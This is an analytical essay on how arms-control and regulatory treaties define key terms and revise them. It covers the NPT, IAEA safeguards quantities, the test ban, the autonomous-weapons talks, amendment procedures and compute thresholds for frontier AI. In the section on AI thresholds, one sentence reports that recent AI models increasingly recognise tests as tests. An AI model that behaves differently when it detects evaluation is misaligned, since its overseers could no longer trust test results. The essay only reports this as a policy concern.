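Institutions mostly came first in this history, though an existing institution also caused trouble. Six West European countries had their own inspectorate, Euratom, and wanted to keep it. The Soviet Union objected that they would be inspecting themselves. The compromise let states sign agreements with the IAEA as a group, which gave Euratom a subordinate role.

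### A date in place of a definition

The NPT is precise about who may have nuclear weapons. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. New technology can't make this definition out of date, because it refers only to past events. The definition is also nearly impossible to amend, because a majority of all members must approve a change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every treaty member on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

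The drawback is that India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It has stayed out, as have Israel and Pakistan. A later cut-off date might have brought them in, but it would also have rewarded them for building the bomb.

The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon, although the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America had already defined one as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner and is suitable for war. The omission has done little harm, partly because the NPT also bans "other nuclear explosive devices". That phrase rules out the argument India made in 1974, that its explosion was peaceful.

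The word "manufacture" has been harder to define, because much of the work that leads to a bomb also has civilian uses. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that the United States did not think a comprehensive definition was possible, and gave examples instead. Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components useful only in a nuclear explosive, but enriching uranium under inspection for a peaceful programme would not. Evidence that the purpose was to acquire a bomb would point towards a violation.

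This resembles the purpose test in the chemical weapons ban, but the NPT created no body to apply it. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement concerns nuclear material, so a government that made only the non-nuclear parts of a bomb might break the NPT without breaking that agreement. Enrichment is the harder case, because a country can come close to a bomb while saying it wants reactor fuel. Iran said this for years, and other governments pointed out that it had built its enrichment plant in secret.

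### Eight kilograms

Under the standard agreement, the aim of inspections is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) says that the negotiators left technical experts to decide what quantity was significant and what counted as timely. The IAEA's standing advisory group spent several years on the problem and proposed figures in 1977. Only the nuclear-weapon states knew from experience how much material a bomb takes, so the agency relied on a UN report from 1967.

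The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium.

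Critics say these figures are far too high. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, written for an American environmental group, Cochran and Paine (1995) wanted the agency to cut them about eightfold, to 1 kilogram of plutonium and 3 of uranium-235. They cited the Nagasaki bomb, which contained 6.1 kilograms of plutonium, and American tests in 1951 that produced explosions of about a kiloton from 1 to 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 to 6 of highly enriched uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that a bomb is possible with less than a significant quantity, but say the figure is for planning and that the agency would not overlook a smaller diversion.

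Cochran and Paine use an example to show why the size of a significant quantity matters. Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from plutonium, and about 15 kilograms a year gets stuck in its equipment. Instruments can measure the stuck plutonium only to within 10%, so the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kilograms a year. Once the uncertainty reaches a significant quantity, it could hide the theft of a bomb's worth, and inspectors have to ask the plant to shut down and clean out its equipment. With a significant quantity of 8 kilograms, the plant reaches that point in a little over five years. With 4 kilograms it would take less than three years, and with 1 kilogram only eight months.

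*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) says that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would mean inspecting about twice as often. Moore thinks that would greatly increase the cost of inspections, and because the agency is chronically short of money, any change becomes a political issue among its members. The figures should be legally easy to revise, because they are not in a treaty and no parliament has to ratify a change.

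The timing of inspections also depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into bomb parts. For plutonium in used reactor fuel, the agency estimated one to three months, so it aimed to detect a loss within three months, which meant visiting reactors four times a year. It set a one-year goal for low-enriched uranium because most enrichment plants in the 1970s could not easily switch to making bomb-grade material. Modern centrifuge plants can switch quickly, and Rosenthal and colleagues say a goal chosen today would be much shorter than a year.

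The agency has responded more readily to new materials. In 1999 its board considered neptunium and americium, two elements that could also be used in a bomb. The board judged that neptunium posed a much lower risk than uranium or plutonium, and that americium posed practically none at the time. It arranged voluntary reporting instead of full safeguards, and the agency wrote to 39 states.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

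Iraq was a member of the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council discovered that it had secretly enriched uranium and worked on a bomb. Some of this work had gone on at the Tuwaitha research centre, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly. On routine inspections they could visit only the locations Iraq had declared. A lower significant quantity would not have helped, because the agency was counting only the material Iraq had declared.

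Governments had disagreed since the 1970s about whether "all" nuclear material included material that a state had not declared. The United States thought it did, while West Germany and Japan thought it did not. In February 1992 the agency's board confirmed that it did. The board also changed its interpretation of the rule that states must report a new plant "as early as possible". States had been allowed to wait until 60 to 90 days before nuclear material arrived, but now they had to report when they decided to build. The agency later used this rule to find Iran and Syria in violation. Neither change required a treaty amendment, although states had to accept the new reporting rule in their detailed arrangements with the agency, and Iran later renounced it.

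The board could not get everything it wanted by reinterpretation. Mayhew (2023) notes that NPT members drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards in 1990 but did not formally adopt them, and that Iraq sped up the work. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, and describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

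Each safeguards agreement is a separate treaty, usually between one state and the agency, so the board could approve a model protocol but could not impose it. Negotiators considered a single treaty that would take effect once enough states had joined, but rejected it because it could not accommodate the different positions of nuclear-weapon states, other NPT members and states outside the NPT. The protocol therefore applies only to states that accept it. It was in force in 127 states at the end of 2016, and the IAEA later counted 136, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. States have some incentive to join, because the agency can inspect less often where it has concluded that nothing is hidden. But Iran signed a protocol in 2003, applied it without ratifying it, and stopped in 2006 when the agency reported it to the Security Council.

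### A ban on explosions of any size

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. The omission matters because weapons laboratories can squeeze small amounts of plutonium with ordinary explosives. If each atom that splits causes, on average, less than one more to split, the reaction dies out and the experiment is called subcritical. If it causes more than one, the reaction grows as it does in a bomb, even if the experiment releases less energy than a kilogram of TNT.

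Early in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States wanted to allow experiments with yields of up to about 2 kilograms of TNT equivalent, Russia wanted up to 10 tonnes, and France wanted more. In August 1995 France and the United States both backed a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and the other nuclear-weapon states eventually agreed. The US government later told the Senate that it had thought defining a nuclear explosion in the treaty was unnecessary and probably problematic. It reads the treaty as banning any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, growing chain reaction and allowing subcritical experiments.

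In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to this standard, which Russia denied. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret test in June 2020, which China also denied. The organisation preparing to run the treaty said data from its worldwide monitoring network could not confirm the American claim. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the experiments the United States first wanted to allow.

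A written definition would clarify what Russia and China had promised, but it would not show what happened underground. On-site inspections under the treaty might show that, but they can begin only once it is in force.

### Plutonium and computing power

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually want its inspectors, and the agency's history suggests that it helps to have an inspectorate before writing detailed rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) looks for lessons for AI in the IAEA and four other security arrangements. It concludes that an AI body would need strong technical expertise and rules that can adapt quickly. The IAEA had the expertise, but it has not changed its plutonium figure in almost fifty years.

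That has been tolerable because plutonium doesn't change. If Cochran and Paine are right, the figure was already too high in 1977, since the tests they cite took place in 1951. Training compute thresholds go out of date much faster. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a threshold would be eight times too high in less than two years, the same error Cochran and Paine allege.

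Inspectors also rely on the fact that a given piece of plutonium can only be in one place. They compare what went into a plant with what came out and treat a shortfall as a warning. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so this check would not detect it. Chips are more like plutonium because inspectors can count them, but chips keep improving, and nobody can say how many it takes to make one dangerous model.

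Inspectors who could visit only declared data centres would learn only about the training runs that developers were willing to declare. After the discovery of Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme, the IAEA's board could reinterpret its existing rules within a year, but it needed each state's consent for new rights of access, and some states still haven't given it. This is a reason to agree on access to undeclared sites at the start of an AI treaty, even if the numbers come later.

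## Why have years of talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

Autonomous weapons find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Governments have discussed them at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and their experts agreed on a definition on 4 September 2026. Eleven weeks later the governments met to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, but could agree only to keep drafting. Defining the term took a lot of time, but it was probably not the main obstacle, because the leading opponents of a treaty still opposed one after accepting the definition.

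### The forum

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 is a framework convention on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its detailed rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, as countries do in the climate talks.

The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose job for years was to discuss the subject. In 2023 the parties told it to write "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without prejudging what kind of instrument that would be. Delegates could therefore draft text that closely resembled treaty clauses, but they could not call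 it a treaty. A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that France reminded the others in the final week that they had no mandate to negotiate one. The group had 30 days of formal meetings in three years.

### From "fully autonomous" to "identify, select and engage"

Early discussions were about "fully autonomous" weapons, not partly autonomous ones that attack only targets a person has picked. Participants could not agree where full autonomy began. Under British military doctrine from 2011, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent", which no weapon could do. In 2018 China listed five features of fully autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so China could support a ban on using it without giving up much.

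In 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described an autonomous weapon as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The US Defense Department had used a similar test, "select and engage", since 2012. Some existing weapons met these tests, which gave delegates real examples to argue about but also gave the countries that owned those weapons a reason to narrow the wording.

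The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked with the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage". In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that the group dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December. Sari would drop it again, because people always do part of the identifying when they write the profile the machine looks for. If the rules cover only weapons that perform all three functions alone, a state might escape them by giving a person a token role in one.

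The version of December 2025, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It came with three clarifications:

- A weapon is still covered if a person sets the parameters of its targets.
- A weapon is still covered if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. This was a compromise over "lethal", a word in the group's mandate that the laws of war do not define.
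- States may change the description later, or exclude some types of weapon.

By the summer of 2026 the draft also excluded a weapon from its description if the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The ICRC (2026) called the draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

### One gun, five wordings

Many warships carry a gun that can track and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because a crew would be too slow. On its automatic setting, it fires at anything that approaches above a certain speed. Suppose it also has a setting in which an officer marks six missiles on a screen and the gun decides when to fire at each. The table shows how five wordings would apply to the gun.

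| Wording | Automatic setting | Officer marks six missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Understands higher-level intent (Britain, 2011) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Selects and engages targets without a person (United States, 2012) | Covered | Not covered |
| Designed primarily to kill people (China, 2026) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Can engage with lethal force, unless people determine the specific group of targets | Covered | Not covered |
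| The same, unless people determine both the group and the moment of engagement | Covered | Covered |

Delegates argued over the last three on 31 August 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. China wanted to cover only weapons designed mainly to kill people, since even a device for lighting up a battlefield might kill someone by accident. In den Bosch replied that the German 88-millimetre gun of the Second World War was built to shoot down aircraft but proved excellent against tanks.

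Pakistan most wanted to add the phrase "moment of engagement" to the text, to cover weapons that wait a long time after someone has chosen their targets, while the situation around them changes. Turkey objected that the phrase would also cover fire-and-forget missiles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find something to attack. Singapore pointed out that nobody launching an ordinary torpedo knows exactly when it will hit. Britain proposed "circumstances" instead, and the United States proposed "the timing of the attack". Czechia did not want the text to cover air defence automatically.

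Before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch put an interpretation on record, according to another United Nations transcript. Under it, a system is judged by what it "is capable of doing", whatever its designers intended. A particular formation that the attackers have identified counts as a specific group of targets, but a category from which the weapon makes its own choice does not. On that reading, the ship's gun is covered on its automatic setting, although it was built to destroy missiles.

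### Geneva, November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked the convention's review conference to open negotiations on a binding protocol and finish them by 2028. Jurist reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Russia delayed the opening of the talks on 16 November in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", though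 few seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft offered to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The experts' group will develop an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had argued for voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the glass as "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots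 agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

### Was the definition to blame?

The lack of an agreed definition is part of the reason. In 2017 Russia said that the main problem in the talks was the lack of working examples of these weapons, and for years the missing definition gave reluctant governments a respectable reason to wait. Debating the definition also took up scarce meeting time. In the last week of a three-year mandate, delegates spent most of the first day on one paragraph. Ireland's delegate said it was futile to look for a watertight wording before negotiations, and doubted that one existed.

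But Russia and the United States were fairly flexible on the definition. On 31 August the Russian delegate gave up the phrase "causing death to a person", which he still thought more accurate, and the American delegate was open to removing "lethal" from "lethal force". Both countries were much tougher on what states would have to do. Later that week, Russian and American negotiators spent about 15 hours cutting the text, according to a summary of Washington Post reporting in InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). They removed a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and another that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. In den Bosch had already deleted a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons, because some delegations considered "shall" to be treaty language, while "should" would have weakened existing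 law.

The agreed description doesn't seem to have changed the position of any leading opponent. A week after the group adopted it, Russia told a preparatory meeting that its position "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. China welcomed the report and asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Austria, which already wanted a treaty, used the agreed text to argue that it was time to negotiate.

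Support may have grown among less committed governments. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The November count was 98, but it also included states that were merely open to a binding instrument, so the increase doesn't measure how many states changed their minds.

States also risked little by agreeing, because the description imposed no new duties and they kept the right to change it. They might well have fought much harder over the same words in a treaty that required them to give up weapons.

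The consensus rule explains more, but it hasn't always prevented agreement. In 1995 the parties to the same convention banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The major armies had little need for those weapons, but they do want autonomous ones, and the consensus rule lets each of them block the other 127 parties. Under majority voting, the seven states could probably have had their negotiations, but Russia and the United States would have been free to refuse the resulting treaty.

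### Leaving, as states did over mines

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now look elsewhere. Governments have done so twice before, once over landmines. In May 1996 the convention's parties tightened the rules on landmines but would not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. They adopted the text in September 1997 at a conference in Oslo that lasted less than three weeks and could decide by a two-thirds vote.

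The new treaty also improved the definition. The older rules covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near, and the treaty dropped "primarily" so that no government could claim a mine was mainly for something else. The United States wanted changes to the definition and an exception for Korea. The other governments refused, and it did not sign.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. In November 2006 the convention's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, and Norway invited governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them set themselves a deadline of 2008. Their draft listed exceptions to the definition but left one entry blank, and delegates filled it in Dublin in May 2008. They exempted weapons with fewer than ten small bombs, if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, can disable itself, and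 can detect and attack a single target on its own.

Both groups agreed on a definition in less than a year and a half. They had set a signing date before they had an agreed text, and no opponent could hold up the work. Their weapons were also easier to define. A landmine has one purpose, which anyone can see from how it is made, so the drafters could define it by its design. Autonomy may be a setting on a gun that also works without it, and an inspector might have to read the software to find out whether the gun has that setting.

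The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. The bans may still have influenced countries that did not join. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016.

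Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3. Russia says that discussing the subject outside the existing talks would be counterproductive. A treaty without Russia and the United States would bind neither of them. The gap would be even bigger in a treaty on frontier AI, since American companies train many of the most capable models.

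## Who can change a treaty's definitions, and how fast?

In September 2026, experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons on the understanding that states could change it later. How useful that right is depends on the procedure for making changes. A small change to a shipping treaty took 17 years, while a single official at the World Health Organization (WHO) can decide within days what counts as an international emergency.

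### Waiting for ratification

The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) defined a "whale catcher" as a ship, which left out aircraft. The definition was in the main text, so every member had to ratify a correction. The *1956 Protocol to the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* added "a helicopter, or other aircraft". Governments signed it on 19 November 1956, and it took effect on 4 May 1959. That was fairly quick, but the convention had fewer than twenty members at the time.

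Amendments take longer in larger organisations. In November 1991, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, voted to add its committee on port paperwork to its founding treaty. The committee already existed, so there was little to dispute. But two-thirds of the members had to accept the change, and it took effect on 7 December 2008, according to i-law's *Amendments to the IMO Convention*.

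Ship safety rules were also hard to change. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none got enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they wrote a new convention that included all the amendments.

### When silence counts as agreement

The 1974 convention uses a procedure called tacit acceptance to change its technical annexes. A change takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the member governments object, or governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Governments that fail to reply therefore no longer hold up a change. Changes generally take effect in 18 to 24 months.

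The treaty on pollution from ships uses the same method. On 10 October 2008 its parties agreed to cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel from 4.5% to 3.5% in 2012 and to 0.5% by 2020. The new rules took effect on 1 July 2010.

Tacit acceptance speeds up a change only after members have voted to adopt it. In April 2025 an IMO committee approved a carbon-pricing system for ships as an amendment to the pollution treaty's annex on air pollution, but adopting it requires a two-thirds majority. That October a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia got the adoption vote postponed for a year, and the United States also wanted to require governments to accept the change explicitly. Members put off the decision again on 4 December 2026, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked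 UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that talks will continue from a weaker text that doesn't specify the new emissions targets.

Some delegations also argued that the air pollution annex does not cover compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Governments that know a change will bind them unless enough others object have good reason to fight over the treaty's scope before the vote.

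### Opting out

The whaling convention keeps its catch limits in a schedule, which its commission of member governments can change by a three-quarters vote. A government that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change. An objection also gives the other governments at least 90 more days to object, so that none has to accept a limit that a competitor has refused. In 1955 eight governments, including Norway, Japan and the Netherlands, opted out of a change to the clause on Antarctic catches.

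In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its circular to governments, *Amendments to the Schedule* (1982), gave them until 4 November to object. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and the moratorium took effect for the other members on 3 February 1983.

Peru soon withdrew its objection to the whaling moratorium. Japan withdrew its objection in stages by 1988, after the United States threatened its fishing rights in American waters, but kept hunting under permits for scientific research. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Norway kept its objection and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. The Netherlands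 and Spain protested, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, but Iceland kept its exemption.

The opt-outs weakened the moratorium among the countries that wanted to hunt whales, where it mattered most. But without the opt-outs, those countries might never have accepted a commission that could vote on their catches. Commercial whaling has also shrunk to three countries, and Reuters' *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated* (2026) reports that Iceland now plans a ban.

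WHO members use a similar procedure for the International Health Regulations, which set out what governments must do about outbreaks that could cross borders. In 2022 they cut the wait before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12. The old 24-month wait still applied to that change, which took effect on 31 May 2024. The next day they adopted amendments that defined a new category, the "pandemic emergency".

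Governments had ten months from formal notice to reject the amendments, until 19 July 2025. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). American officials complained, among other things, that the wording was vague and broad. The Ugandan newspaper New Vision reported that 11 of the 196 parties rejected the amendments, and the older version still applies to them.

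### Decisions with no waiting period

A conference of the parties can also settle a term by a decision that no country has to ratify. In 1997 the parties to the ozone treaty agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on later. The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, then held an extra meeting in March 2004 and allowed it 8,942 tonnes.

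An official can act faster still. Under the health regulations, WHO's Director-General decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. On 21 July 2022 the committee met to discuss mpox and split nine to six against declaring an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one two days later. He applied the existing definition, but it is so general that his judgement decides most cases.

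| Route | Case | Start | In effect | Delay | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment that two-thirds must accept | IMO's paperwork committee | 7 Nov 1991 | 7 Dec 2008 | 17 years | All members |
| Amendment that all must ratify | Aircraft as "whale catchers" | 19 Nov 1956 | 4 May 1959 | 2½ years | All members |
| Tacit acceptance | Sulphur in ships' fuel | 10 Oct 2008 | 1 July 2010 | 21 months | Parties that did not object |
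| Regulations with an opt-out | "Pandemic emergency" | 1 June 2024 | 19 Sept 2025 | 16 months | Parties that did not reject it |
| Annex change with an opt-out | Whaling moratorium | 24 July 1982 | 3 Feb 1983 | 6 months | Members that did not object |
| Conference decision | Methyl bromide exemptions | Nov 2003 | March 2004 | 4 months | Disputed |
| Decision by an official | Mpox emergency | 21 July 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 2 days | Nobody; it leads to recommendations |

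The first five delays are measured from the adoption or signing of the change, so they exclude the negotiations. The last two are measured from the meeting that took up the question, because those decisions needed no further step. The Novichok listing took 600 days from proposal to effect.

In these cases the faster routes mostly bind fewer states, or bind them less firmly. The ozone adjustment rule is an exception because it is fast and binds every party.

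These delays would matter more for AI than for whaling. If computing needs fell by two-thirds a year, as supposed in the plutonium comparison, a training compute threshold that was right on the day of the vote would be nearly seven times the right level after 21 months, and less than twice the right level after six months.

### New meanings for old words

Sometimes a definition changes while the text stays the same. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also take into account any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. An early draft of the convention would have let practice modify a treaty, but governments deleted that article in 1968. Parties can therefore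 clarify a term informally but are supposed to use the amendment procedure to replace it, though it is often hard to tell the two apart.

Courts have also decided that the meaning of some treaty terms was always meant to change. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to use Nicaragua's San Juan river for purposes of "comercio". Nicaragua argued that in 1858 the word meant trade in goods, but in 2009 the International Court of Justice ruled that it now covered carrying tourists. The court reasoned that parties who choose a generic term for a treaty of indefinite duration must have known that the term's meaning would probably evolve.

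An American court reasoned similarly in 1975, after terrorists attacked passengers waiting to board a flight in Athens. Under a 1929 treaty, the airline was liable only if the passengers had begun "embarking". The judges took a 1966 agreement among airlines as evidence of what the treaty's members now expected, and ruled for the passengers.

A majority can't always rewrite a term in this way. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not whaling "for purposes of scientific research", which the whaling convention allows. But the court would not treat the whaling commission's resolutions on research whaling as later agreements about the convention's meaning, because many had passed without Japan's support. The 2021 chemical weapons decision on law enforcement may not count as such an agreement either, because ten governments opposed it.

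Evolving interpretation would help an AI treaty only with some definitions. A court could accept that "frontier model" means something different in 2036, but it could hardly read a threshold of 10^26 operations as 10^24.

### Rules that nobody ratified

The main objection to fast routes is that they bind states to rules their legislatures never approved. Under tacit acceptance, a busy ministry can commit its country by missing a deadline. The membership that makes the rules can also change, as when the whaling commission roughly doubled in the few years before the 1982 vote, mostly because countries that didn't hunt whales had joined.

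The methyl bromide decision brought this objection before an American court. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the full amount that the parties had agreed on. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had ignored the parties' condition that users should draw on existing stocks first. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

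In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim, holding that the parties' decisions "are not 'law'" that American courts can enforce. The judges reasoned that if the Senate approved a treaty with Germany and France to save fuel, and delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would say that American law had changed. Treating the decisions as law, they wrote, would raise serious constitutional questions about giving an international body the power to legislate.

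The judges also distinguished between interpreting a treaty and filling its gaps. A later decision can help clarify an ambiguous word, but the ozone treaty contained no details of the critical-use exemption to interpret, only an "agreement to agree". An AI treaty that left "frontier model" for a conference to define could face the same problem.

The ruling is narrower than it may sound. In *NRDC v. EPA* (Opinio Juris, 2006), a lawyer who had advised the US delegation when the parties made these decisions objected that a decision can bind the United States internationally even if its courts cannot enforce it. The lawyer had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions entirely lacked legal force. But if its courts cannot enforce a decision, a government that ignores it has to answer only to other governments.

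### Limiting the fast routes

One reply to the objection is that states consent to later changes when they ratify the clause that allows them, and that they can leave the treaty. But leaving is a weak safeguard where the treaty controls something a country needs. If a country left the ship safety treaty, foreign ports would still inspect its ships.

Supermajorities protect states better, depending on how the treaty measures support. The tonnage test in shipping gives the most weight to countries with the most registered shipping, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world's tonnage. A similar test based on AI computing power could let the United States block any change alone. Supermajorities also make mistakes hard to undo. The International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling applies "until the Commission decides otherwise",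 which takes another three-quarters vote. The commission promised to review it by 1990 and has never set new commercial limits. The sponsors of the latest attempt to reopen the question gave up on the last day of the meeting (Kessler 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless members renew it, would have helped the whaling countries. If the moratorium had been set to expire in 1990, just over a quarter of the votes could have blocked its renewal. WHO's emergency recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Sunset clauses suit emergencies, but a safety limit that lapses without a new agreement gives reluctant states a reason to drag out the talks.

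Legislators can also approve a range in advance. Congress did this for ozone when it wrote the parties' adjustments into American law but told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide no faster than the treaty, as it stood on 21 October 1998, required. Some AI laws also let regulators update a threshold. A treaty could set its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations and let a technical body move it between 10^25 and 10^27. If computing needs fell at that rate, the body would reach the bottom of the range in about two years. Lowering the bottom by each further factor of ten would add about two years, but would leave legislators less sure which companies they had agreed to regulate.

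## Why do thresholds for frontier AI go out of date?

If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a threshold that can be lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 operations will reach the bottom of that range in about two years. That rate fits the years up to 2025 fairly well. Progress has probably been faster in 2026, so the range would run out sooner than the legislators who approved it expected.

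Thresholds based on tests of ability don't go out of date in this way. But models soon reach the top scores, and recent ones increasingly recognise some tests as tests.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of chips, times the operations each chip does per second, times the seconds they run. Suppose a developer has 25,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second but average 40% of that. Together they do 10^19 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each about as fast as the chips in this example. It could finish the same run in about two days.

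Regulators like to measure training compute because a developer can report the planned total before the model exists. The developer has to book chips and electricity before training starts, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. The total is also hard to dispute because inspectors can compare it with purchase records and power bills.

The parties would still have to agree on which computation to count. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It uses another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, and 3 × 10^25 on running an older model to write practice problems. If only pretraining counts, the model is below a threshold of 10^26. If reinforcement learning counts too, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Adding the practice problems brings the total to 1.4 × 10^26.

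### What the count misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models on every combination of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Switching from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing, and switching to 2025 model designs helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, and they think careful data selection may matter less for large models.

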